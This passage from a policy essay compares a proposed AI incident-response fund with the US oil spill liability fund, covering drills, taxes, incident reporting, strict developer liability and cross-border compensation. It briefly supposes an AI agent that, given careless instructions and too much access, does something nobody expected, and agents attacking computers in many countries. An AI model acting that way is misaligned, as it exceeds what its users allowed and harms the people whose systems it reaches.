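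The team would also need regular practice. The public body could stage an unannounced mock breach once a year and measure how long each developer took to cut off the model and produce its logs. Otherwise, after a few years without a real breach, the AI industry might have the same shortage of experienced responders that the oil industry had in 2009.

### Where oil is easier

Oil is easy to tax because one barrel is much like another, although even oil has caused disputes over definitions. The IRS decided in 2011 that the tax did not cover crude from oil sands, even though the fund can pay to clean it up. A million tokens from a small chatbot and a million from an agent that can break into computers may pose very different risks. A fund for a single kind of AI product has less trouble with such differences. *The AI Liability Puzzle* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for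 a fund for people hurt in crashes of self-driving vehicles, financed through a sales tax on the vehicles.

A plane can spot an oil slick, but a developer may be the only one that knows its model has caused an incident. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask whether a laboratory that found a dangerous flaw would tell anyone or quietly fix it. They propose a national hub for voluntary reports, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A hub would make reporting easier for willing companies, but a response fund also needs reports from unwilling ones. Responders can skim oil without a shipowner's trade secrets, but they may need the developer's help with an AI incident, since it may be the only party able to shut the model down.

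The cause of an AI incident may also be disputed. A customer might give an agent careless instructions, a second company's software might give it too much access, and the model might then do something that neither expected. The oil law avoids a long argument at the start by naming a responsible party, such as the ship's owner or operator, which must pay even if nobody proves negligence. That party can seek contributions from others later. BP obtained $4 billion from Anadarko and about $1.07 billion from MOEX, two other responsible parties.

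An AI law could name the developer in the same way. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, which suits harms that take time to surface. They would still need to show that a particular developer's model was involved, so investigators and good logs would still be necessary.

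An attack by AI agents could reach computers in 30 countries within minutes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the law has not settled who should compensate victims when AI causes harm across borders. The American oil fund covers spills in American waters, up to 200 nautical miles from shore. More than 100 other countries belong to an international oil compensation fund, which charges companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Governments could likewise charge AI developers for sales in each member country and use the money for emergency help to victims there, wherever the developer is based.
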